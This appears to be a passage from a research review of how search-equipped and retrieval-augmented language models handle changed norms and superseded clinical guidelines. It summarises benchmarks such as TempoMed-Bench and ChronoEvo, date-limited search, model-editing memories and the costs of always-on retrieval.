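An outdated norm in a query is harder to correct automatically. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested how a wrong assumption affects a search. Agents received questions about fictional people and events, each with its own collection of 19 to 29 short documents. In some trials, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it.

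The wrong suggestion lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy by 43.5 percentage points. The share of trials in which its searches returned any document supporting the right answer fell by 55.5 points, so most of the loss came from its queries. GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5 opened the right documents about as often as they did without the suggestion, but their accuracy still fell by 15 and 21 points, so they failed the third condition. The suggestion had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5.

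A user who asks for a leaflet also uses the old term, but doesn't suggest it as an answer to check. The agents' own hypotheses had smaller and less consistent effects than the users' suggestions. The documents for the right and wrong answers also used different vocabularies, so a query that repeated the wrong name mostly matched the wrong documents. A notice about a disability's new name usually includes the old one too, so a search for the old term should find it more easily.

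### Whether a document reports the change

After a gradual shift in attitudes, there may be plenty of relevant pages but none that reports the shift.

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, found a similar gap with questions that have no answer, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Only 13 to 22 percent of the documents that models retrieved for such questions indicated that the question was unanswerable. The six models tested declined to answer 89 to 99 percent of the time when all the classified evidence indicated that a question was unanswerable, but only 16 to 20 percent of the time when all of it seemed to support an answer.

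The comparison with norms is loose, because a question about manners has good answers. But pages of confident advice about party photographs probably outnumber pages that mention that opinion has changed, so a search in case C could leave the model more confident in the old norm. The search would help if it returned recent complaints from parents, since even a few could lead the model to suggest asking first.

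Limiting a search by date can remove some of the older pages. In *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use*, Xian, Cui and colleagues (2025) describe a search tool that covers only material dated between two chosen points. They hid half or three quarters of the words in the abstracts of scientific papers, then had agents fill the gaps using Google searches that ended three years before each paper's publication, at publication, or three years after. The end date affected how closely the results matched the original abstracts, though less so for the more capable models. All three models tested are now old, and filling gaps in abstracts is very different from giving advice.

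For norms, a developer could set $t_1$ to the model's training cutoff. A search for the term would then return only pages dated after the cutoff, so fewer other pages could outrank the notice. But many of those pages would still use the old term, and the search could miss a notice that has no date.

Date limits could also help test always-on retrieval. Phukan and colleagues turned search off to find out what agents would have recommended before an event, because they considered it infeasible to block every page that reported it. A tester could instead approximate the two worlds by running the leaflet request twice, once with searches that end the day before the notice and once with no end date. If the old term appeared in both leaflets, the searches would be missing the change. The method is imperfect because a page with an old date may include later edits.

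### Old documents that override right answers

Searching for every request can also make correct answers wrong. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which an official source had replaced an earlier answer, many of them changes in written norms. The researchers took questions that a model answered correctly without retrieval, added one outdated document to the input, and counted how often the answer became wrong.

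With no instruction to trust the document, this happened in 30 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's answers and 37 percent of Qwen2.5 7B's. Telling the models to follow the document raised the figures to 66 and 75 percent. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, was also affected, with one outdated document overturning 74 of 83 medical answers that it had previously got right.

This mistake is the opposite of stale recall, because the model had the current answer and the search replaced it with an old one. When a norm has changed since the training cutoff, an old page confirms the outdated answer the model already has stored. Ahmed and colleagues found more encouraging results with current documents, which four open models followed in 97 to 100 percent of trials. But each test document was a short statement of one recommendation. A real search returns a mix of old and new pages, and a model may use only part of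 a longer document such as a revised guideline.

The order of the documents in that mixture can matter. In another experiment, Xiao and Yu gave agents a page of search results with one document for the right answer, one for a wrong answer and one neutral document. Putting the wrong document first made nine of the ten models more likely to give the wrong answer, by 8 to 66 points, and the effect on the tenth was uncertain. When the models received the full text of all the evidence instead, the order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten. The two setups differed in other ways too, but the result is a reason to put the text of a notice directly into the model's input rather than letting the model choose which results to open.

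A publication date helps the model only a little. Ahmed and colleagues took 50 of their cases and showed models the same old document, dating the question once before and once after the recommendation was replaced. The date alone changed the answers only slightly. When the input also included the date the recommendation stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. A notice that gives the date a new term replaces the old one is therefore much more useful than a dated page that merely uses the old term.

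The researchers also tried to fix the problem before the documents reached the model. They ranked each set of one current and two outdated documents by relevance, recency and signs that one document had replaced another. With accurate dates, ranking reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 points. The gain was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push outdated documents to the top.

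### Chronos and the order of events

Chronos goes further by arranging retrieved information on a timeline. Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, developed it alongside a benchmark of knowledge that changed between January 2024 and October 2025. They stored each change as a subject, a relation, an object and a date, as in "world's richest person, held by, Larry Ellison, 10 September 2025". The method has four steps:

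1. **Analyse.** The model picks out the people or things in the question and the period it concerns.
2. **Retrieve.** The system ranks entries by similarity in meaning and closeness in time.
3. **Order.** It puts the entries on a timeline, adds older events from the model's stored knowledge, and searches again if something seems to be missing. It also links successive entries about the same person or thing.
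4. **Answer.** The model answers from the timeline.

The score in the second step is

$$\text{score} = \alpha \cdot \text{similarity} + (1-\alpha)\, e^{-\Delta/\tau}$$

where Δ is how far the entry's date falls outside the period in question, *τ* sets how fast relevance fades, and *α* sets the balance between meaning and time. The table applies this formula to web pages for a question about today, with invented similarities, *α* = 0.5 and *τ* = 1 year.

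| Page | Similarity | Age | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old advice page with the old term | 0.8 | 10 years | 0.40 |
| Notice of the new term | 0.6 | 6 months | 0.60 |
| Recent page that still uses the old term | 0.8 | 1 month | 0.86 |

The formula ranks the notice above the old advice page but below the recent page that repeats the old term. A timeline entry for the replacement could correct this by showing the model that the new term came after the old one.

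The next table gives GPT-4o's accuracy on the benchmark, in percent. Plain retrieval means one search before the answer.

| Type of question | No retrieval | Plain retrieval | Chronos |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact from 2024–25 | 14.8 | 86.7 | 96.3 |
| Several dates, one subject | 3.2 | 50.5 | 66.5 |
| Several subjects and dates | 5.1 | 25.4 | 71.2 |
| Facts from before 2024 | 61.3 | 9.9 | 64.0 |

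The last row shows that retrieving for every question can reduce accuracy. The collection covered only 2024 and 2025, so a search for an earlier fact returned nothing useful and apparently kept the model from giving an answer it already had. Chronos avoided this by adding events from stored knowledge. Without that step, its accuracy on these questions fell to 6.3 percent.

All the models in this test had training cutoffs in 2023, and the questions stated what to find. But Chronos might do better than a plain search in case B, because it looks up the things a request mentions. The leaflet request mentions the disability, so Chronos could find an entry about its new name even though the user didn't ask for it. Nobody appears to have tested this with norms.

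### What constant searching costs

Xie and colleagues tested models with and without search on 1,188 questions, half of which had no proper answer. On average across nine models, search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5 to 68.8 percent. But the share of the other questions that the models correctly declined to answer fell from 54.7 to 47.7 percent. For ambiguous questions, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", it fell from 27.7 to 22.0 percent. Norms often depend on the country, so a search could similarly make a model less likely to ask which country the user means.

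Their cost measure, tokens per correctness, divides the total cost of all answers by the number of correct ones. The cost of one answer is

$$\text{cost} = g + 0.25x + 500s$$

where *g* is the number of tokens the model writes, *x* the number in its input and *s* the number of searches. The average cost per correct response doubled with search, from 382 to 765. When the researchers let o4-mini search up to 19 times, its accuracy on answerable questions peaked at about seven searches while the cost kept rising.

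These figures are weak evidence about the benefit of finding recent changes, because few of the questions depended on such changes. When six of the models searched a copy of Wikipedia from 2018 instead of 2025, their average accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 71.4 to 71.1 percent.

By the same formula, a norm search that adds 2,000 tokens to the input costs roughly 0.25 × 2,000 + 500 = 1,000. Suppose the model searches on every request, and 5 percent of requests depend on a norm that has changed. If the searches catch every change, each corrected answer costs 20,000. If poor queries mean that they catch only 17 percent, as in the invented figures for case B, each one costs about 118,000.

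Developers can reduce the cost of searching by shortening what the model reads. According to Anthropic, its basic search tool puts every result into Claude's input, while newer versions have Claude write code to filter the results first. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* reports that filtering raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 45.3 to 61.6 percent on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. But filtering could hide a silent change, because a filter designed to keep material about symptoms and support groups could remove the one sentence that gives the disability's new name.

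### Checking every assumption

A stronger form of always-on retrieval searches for the assumptions behind an answer as well as its subject. Phukan and colleagues discuss an instruction to verify all the facts an answer relies on before finalising it. They expect it to help but didn't test it. The full procedure would be:

1. **Draft.** The model writes an answer.
2. **List.** It lists everything the draft takes for granted, including what the draft never states.
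3. **Check.** The system searches for each item on the list.
4. **Replace and repeat.** The model replaces whatever failed and checks the assumptions behind the replacement.

Phukan and colleagues object that this scales poorly. Suppose an answer recommends *k* people, each recommendation rests on *m* assumptions, and a share *f* of candidates fail. The expected number of checks is

$$\frac{km}{1-f}$$

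Five people with three assumptions each would require about 17 searches at a failure rate of 10 percent. For a leaflet that relies on eight norms, separate searches would come to 8,000 at the rate above, probably many times the total for writing the leaflet. A new term would then need its own check, such as whether the user's country has adopted it.

Instructions to look for contrary evidence can also lower accuracy. Xiao and Yu told agents to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis after a user had suggested a wrong answer. Accuracy rose by 23.0 points for Qwen3-Next and 30.1 for GLM-5 but fell by 10.5 for MiniMax M2.5, even though MiniMax opened contrary evidence more often. A developer would need to test such an instruction on the model they plan to use.

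A more basic objection is that an agent can check only the assumptions it thinks to list. Phukan and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to go on safari next month. An agent might confirm that a famous reserve is open without learning that a drought has driven the animals elsewhere. An agent that knew about the drought could easily infer that sightings would be poor, but it is hard to list in advance everything that could spoil a safari.

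A new norm can create the same problem. Suppose the professional body in case B now also expects every leaflet to include a page written for the child. A draft without that page contains no sentence that an agent would think to check. A fixed checklist of terminology, guidelines, laws, consent and expected contents would make the listing step depend less on the model, but somebody would have to think of those categories.

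In case A, the term is the one obvious item to check, so the procedure adds little to an ordinary search. In case B, the procedure works if the model lists the term, because a search for it would find the notice. In case C, the model could easily list the assumption that most parents won't mind, but a search might not confirm or refute it. Listing the assumption could still help, because the model could rewrite its advice so it doesn't depend on what most parents think.

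### A store of recorded changes

In the other strong form, the system starts from a list of known changes and checks whether any of them affects the request, rather than starting from the request and looking for changes. Anthropic's instruction about the disconnected helpline is a list of this kind with a single entry. A longer list needs a way to pick out the relevant entries.

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, developed an early mechanism called SERAC. It leaves the original model unchanged and adds three parts: a memory of changes, a scope classifier that estimates whether a change affects a request, and a small second model that answers when one does. If *g*(*z*, *x*) is the estimated probability that change *z* affects request *x*, the system finds the highest value in the memory:

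$$\beta = \max_i\, g(z_i, x)$$

If *β* is below 0.5, the original model answers as usual. Otherwise the second model answers, with the request and the most relevant change in its input.

In the faster version of the classifier, *g* = *e*^(−*d*²), where *d* is the distance between numerical representations of the change and the request. A change is therefore in scope when *d* is at most about 0.83. With an invented distance of 0.7, the leaflet request would score 0.61, and the system would apply the new term. A request to transcribe a 1990 article that uses the old term might have a distance of 0.75 and score 0.57, so the system would apply the new term there too, although the transcript should keep the old one.

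Mitchell and colleagues trained the classifier on pairs of changes and requests, some in scope and some not. The harder pairs included in-scope requests worded quite differently from the change, such as "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" for a change in who is prime minister. They also included out-of-scope requests that resembled the change, such as a question about the class of one naval ship when the correction was about another.

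They also cited changing public sentiment as a reason to update models, and tested changes of opinion such as "Topic: vaccines, Sentiment: positive". After this change, a small chatbot that had expressed distrust of vaccines expressed a positive view of them. But such an entry changes only the opinion the model expresses, whereas an entry for a social norm would have to describe what people in a particular group now expect of one another.

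SERAC's second model now looks unnecessary. In 2022, models didn't always follow information placed in their input, but Ahmed and colleagues found that newer ones nearly always follow a short, current statement. A current system could therefore insert the relevant record and let the main model answer. Liu and colleagues' benchmark gives some support to storing changes as text. On questions about one recent fact, Llama 3.1 8B got 11.3 percent right without help and 11.1 percent with WISE, a 2024 method that gives the model a separate memory for edits. With plain retrieval from the dated entries, it got 80.3 percent.

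Inserting records would also avoid another limit of SERAC, which applies only one change per request. A leaflet may depend on several.

Searching a store takes little computation, because the system can compute the representations of its entries in advance, but false matches become a problem as the store grows. If each of 10,000 entries had an independent 0.01 percent chance of falsely matching a request, about 63 percent of requests would match at least one irrelevant entry. A false match does less harm when the model can ignore the retrieved record than when a second model takes over the answer.

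The greater difficulty is keeping the store complete. Someone has to notice each change, or the system has to look up a list of norms at regular intervals. All users would share the results of regular lookups. Checking 5,000 terms once a month takes 60,000 searches a year, while always-on retrieval takes a million searches for a million requests. The store could still be up to a month out of date.

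In case A, the store gives the right answer if it includes the new term, though an ordinary search would probably find it too. A store helps most in case B. The request contains the old term, so even a simple word match would find the entry, and the model wouldn't have to flag the term as possibly outdated. If the user described the disability without naming it, the system could check the model's draft against the store instead.

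Case C has no notice to record. An organisation could survey parents about whether they expect others to ask before posting photographs, and add the result to the store with its date and country. The scope classifier could then match it to the user's question. However, someone would have to suspect that the norm was changing and pay for the survey before the user asked.

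## Clinical guidelines as a test case

A clinical guideline is a document in which a medical society or health authority recommends how clinicians should diagnose or treat a condition. The issuing body revises it every few years, dates each version and usually keeps the old ones in its archives. Researchers can therefore look up the right answer for any date and check whether a model gives the current one. They can't do this for informal norms, such as what parents expect of each other when posting photographs of a party.

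### How far guidelines resemble other norms

One example of changed guidance in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) concerns patients whose rectal tumour has disappeared after initial treatment. In 2021, a guideline from Spanish cancer societies advised doctors to reserve "watch and wait", which means monitoring the patient instead of operating, for clinical trials and individually selected patients. The 2025 version tells doctors to present it as an option whenever tests clearly confirm that the tumour has gone.

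A clinical guideline, like the standard term for a disability, is written down, tells people what to do, and changes by official decision rather than gradually. A request for help with a patient can also depend on a revised guideline without mentioning it, just as the leaflet in case B depends on the new term.

Clinical guidelines differ from social norms in two ways. A medical authority decides what the guideline answer is, so a grader can mark a model's answer right or wrong, whereas nobody has the authority to decide the etiquette of party photographs. (Medical authorities sometimes disagree, but each one's answer is on record.) Guideline revisions also mostly follow evidence. The Spanish societies changed their advice because watch and wait had given results comparable to surgery, and a model that had learned about those results might recommend watch and wait without having seen the new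 guideline. There is rarely comparable evidence that a term is about to become unacceptable. A model's score on revised guidelines may therefore overstate how well it would do on social norms.

Dated versions of guidelines also let researchers measure how much an outdated answer key distorts test results. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, retrained the small model Qwen3-4B on current American cancer guidelines. Its accuracy on lung cancer cases rose from 44.8 to 58.4 percent in a test that follows those guidelines. On MedGUIDE, an older test whose lung cancer answers are largely out of date, it fell from 32.7 to 23.2 percent, so a developer who relied on those questions would have rejected the better model. The retraining probably didn't damage the model, because accuracy on MedGUIDE's liver cancer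 questions, where the guidance had not changed, rose from 63.1 to 82.1 percent.

### TempoMed-Bench

Guan and colleagues turned guideline histories into a benchmark called TempoMed-Bench, in four steps:

1. **Collect.** They searched an open archive of medical papers for possible guidelines and found 23,195.
2. **Link.** A language model picked out the genuine guidelines and matched them with earlier versions by the same organisation on the same topic. This gave 3,411 histories.
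3. **Compare.** Where the full text of both versions was available, a model looked for recommendations that had changed for the same patients and the same decision. A second model rejected differences that were only matters of wording or detail, which left 721.
4. **Ask.** A model wrote an exam-style question for each difference. The options were the new recommendation, the old one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know".

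One question describes a Korean woman with diabetes, a large waist and a body mass index (BMI) of 24.2. Under the Korean obesity society's 2022 guideline, she was not obese because her BMI was below 25. Under the 2024 guideline, her waist measurement helps confirm excess fat, and she counts as clinically obese. Because the question names the society and the year, it is a direct request and doesn't test whether a model would think to check a guideline that nobody had mentioned.

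GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7 percent of the time, the old one 15.1 percent and one of the two other wrong answers 2.9 percent, so most of its wrong recommendations had once been right. It said it didn't know in only 2.5 percent of cases. Most of the outdated answers probably have less to do with the model's training cutoff than with the training data, where old text seems to outweigh new text. The newer guidelines date from 2008 to 2026, and many appeared well before the cutoff.

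The year-by-year results fit that reading. Accuracy fell gradually as the newer guideline became more recent, with no sharp drop at the cutoff, and Guan and colleagues suggest that recent guidance appears less often in training data. Models may also have guessed some answers correctly. In one of the published examples, the current recommendation is by far the longest and most thorough option, so a model could pick it without knowing the guideline.

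The researchers then changed the year in each question to that of the older guideline, which made the old recommendation the right answer. Accuracy on this superseded guidance was 25 to 54 percent of accuracy on current guidance, depending on the model. The models don't reliably connect a recommendation with its date, so a date in the prompt is less likely to bring out the right version, although a preference for the newest version a model has learned would suit someone who wants today's advice.

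In another test, models had to say, for each year from 2000 to 2026, whether they agreed with the old recommendation and with the new one. GPT-5's answers switched in the right year for 3.6 percent of the guidelines and followed no coherent pattern for 78.2 percent. The percentages fit a sample of 55, so 3.6 percent would be two guidelines. The standard was harsh, since a model had to endorse the old recommendation even for years when the older guideline may not yet have existed.

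### What search did and did not fix

Guan and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 two kinds of search: ToolUniverse, a collection of biomedical tools that a model can call, and Biomni, a ready-made research agent. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and search | Current guidance | Superseded guidance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 78.1 | 27.4 |
| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | 76.9 | 30.9 |
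| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | 79.2 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5 alone | 79.7 | 37.7 |
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | 85.3 | 51.9 |
| GPT-5 with Biomni | 76.6 | 43.6 |

The scores without search are higher than GPT-5's 70.7 percent in the main test, probably because the researchers left invalid answers and "I don't know" out of these scores. Leaving them out would produce almost exactly this difference.

Search improved scores on superseded guidance in all four combinations, by 2 to 14 points. On current guidance, only GPT-5 with ToolUniverse improved much, and search removed little more than a quarter of its errors. Two of the other three combinations did slightly worse than the model alone. These results are weak, given that the questions name the exact document to look up.

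Guan and colleagues blame conflicting search results and give as an example a question about what a 2022 Spanish guideline recommends for follow-up after treatment for a rare tumour of the digestive tract. The agent found the guideline, along with several others on the same tumour, and answered wrongly. But it may have erred because it answered from a fragment of the relevant recommendation. The published record of its searches shows the guideline's abstract and a few short excerpts, one of which calls for closer follow-up in the two years after drug treatment stops, but not the full text.

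### Patient cases that turn on a change

A test by Google researchers comes closer to silent norm drift. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) compared the December 2025 and September 2026 versions of BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians. Of 283 revised American topics, 140 had changes that would alter a clinician's decision. A language model wrote 630 patient cases around these changes, for example by giving a patient a laboratory value between the old threshold and the new one. The cases never mention an update, and the model being tested has to write a full management plan.

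Seven of Google's Gemini models followed the new guidance in 70.9 percent of cases on average without any help, which is surprisingly high for such recent changes. One likely reason is that a reference work summarises earlier trials and guidelines, so the models may already have learned the evidence behind a revision.

Searching the web for every case raised the average score by 4.6 points, less than a third of the 15.0-point gain from putting the revised text directly into the input. Supplying the old text instead lowered every model's score below its unaided level, which is consistent with the harm from outdated documents that Ahmed and colleagues measured.

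On a separate set of 3,200 ordinary cases, most of which presumably did not depend on a recent change, search raised the average score by only 0.8 points. A developer who tested search on typical requests might therefore miss its benefit and reasonably conclude that it was hardly worth using.

Bergamaschi and colleagues suggest that a single round of searching can miss a recent revision or return older and foreign sources. The way retrieval systems rank documents makes this worse. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes a limit from 30 days to 60. The two versions are almost equally similar to a question about the limit, so ranking by similarity alone doesn't show which is in force. The paper cites a version-tracking system that correctly answered 90 percent of questions about changing documents, compared with 58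 percent for plain retrieval. *SentryLine* (2026) reports that no earlier clinical question-answering system detected superseded recommendations.

These results have limits. A Gemini model graded the plans. Its grades agreed well with doctors' grades on other cases, but nobody had checked them on the cases about changed guidance. BMJ Best Practice is also only one publisher's view, so a plan that departs from it may still follow another respectable guideline.

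### ChronoEvo: when the model already has the new text

Even with the revised text, the Gemini models did not come close to a perfect score. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) studied this last step separately in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*. Their benchmark, ChronoEvo, has 1,709 revisions drawn from the guideline histories behind TempoMed-Bench. A model receives the old recommendation, the supporting passage from the new guideline and the year of each, and is explicitly asked to update the recommendation. It therefore does not have to recognize that the recommendation may be outdated or search for the new guideline.

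GPT-5 then graded each answer on three points. An answer recognises the revision if it reflects the direction of the change, and it is clinically correct if it is consistent with the new guidance. It fully incorporates the revision only if it includes every clinically important part. An answer that included offering watch and wait, but omitted the requirement that tests confirm the tumour has gone, would recognise the Spanish revision without fully incorporating it.

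The table gives results for the strongest and weakest of the 14 models, ranked by full incorporation, and for the model the researchers studied in most detail.

| Model | Recognised | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

Every model recognised far more revisions than it fully incorporated. Larger models did better overall, but this gap barely narrowed with size in any model family. Two doctors assessed 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers and judged that 52.0 percent fully incorporated the revision, compared with GPT-5's 57.3 percent.

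The gap between recognising a revision and fully incorporating it was widest when a new recommendation replaced an old one, as a new term does when a professional body changes its terminology. Qwen3-4B recognised 94.5 percent of replacements but fully incorporated only 41.1 percent. However, there were only 73 replacements, and the overall variation among types of revision could be due to chance.

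These figures mostly reflect faults other than the use of old norms. Qwen3-4B retained outdated content in 5.9 percent of its answers, so at most about one in seven of its incomplete answers had this fault. Many of the others left out a detail or a condition, or got the strength of a recommendation wrong. The models also had instructions to be concise, which may have led them to omit some details. The results are therefore compatible with Ahmed and colleagues' finding that models almost always follow a short, current document.

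Zeng and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B to prioritize the updated evidence over older guidance. Retention of outdated content fell from 5.9 to 4.3 percent, and clinical correctness rose from 80.2 to 82.6 percent. The change in full incorporation, from 58.5 to 59.3 percent, was within the margin of error. Such an instruction is easy to add and worth including, but it mostly reduces retention of outdated content, which is less common than failure to fully incorporate the new evidence.

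A new term for a disability should be easier for a model to apply than most guideline revisions because it is only a few words long. Qwen3-4B incorporated all of a new recommendation less often when the recommendation was longer. A new rule about what a leaflet must contain, with exceptions for age and severity, would be more like the recommendations in ChronoEvo.

### A ceiling on correct answers

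Always-on retrieval depends on the query, the document and the model's use of it. Any other set-up also depends on its trigger. If the model would otherwise give the old answer, the share of changed norms that it answers correctly is at most

$$P(\text{fires}) \times P(\text{found} \mid \text{fires}) \times P(\text{fully used} \mid \text{found})$$

"Found" combines the query and the document. The figures in the table are illustrative, and the chances of firing are invented. The 0.31 is the share of the possible gain that web search delivered in Bergamaschi and colleagues' test (4.6 of 15.0 points). The 0.80 represents a hypothetical better search, and the 0.78 is GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of full incorporation.

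| Set-up | Fires | Found | Fully used | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty trigger | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.78 | 2% |
| Agent decides | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.78 | 12% |
| Always-on retrieval | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.78 | 24% |
| Uncertainty trigger, better search | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 6% |
| Always-on retrieval, better search | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 62% |

With these figures, even with a perfect trigger, the model would get three quarters of the changed norms wrong, and a much better search would help very little if the trigger rarely fired. The standard for judging the last step matters less. If clinical correctness were enough, 0.92 would replace 0.78, and the ceiling for always-on retrieval with today's search would rise only from 24 to about 28 percent.

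The table is probably unfair to agents, because it gives every set-up the same chance of finding the change. An agent that searches because it suspects a particular norm has changed will tend to look up that norm, while a system that searches every time may look up only the general subject. The ceiling also doesn't apply to changes that a model can work out from evidence it has learned, as the Gemini models seem to have done in many of the patient cases.

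None of these guideline tests measures how often a trigger fires when it should. Guan and colleagues' questions name the guideline, Bergamaschi and colleagues' system searched every time, and ChronoEvo supplies the text. The best illustration of this missing factor is still the LLMLagBench exchange in which Llama 3.1 70B generated advice on workers' blood lead from superseded thresholds, with no sign of doubt. If the model's confidence was as high as its wording suggested, an uncertainty trigger would not have fired. The first factor would then have been zero, making the product zero however good the search was. Pęzik and colleagues warn that access to search may not solve this, since a model can fail to detect that a question depends on the date.

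Researchers could get the missing figure by rerunning Bergamaschi and colleagues' patient cases with search available but optional, and counting how often the model looks up the guidance that has changed.
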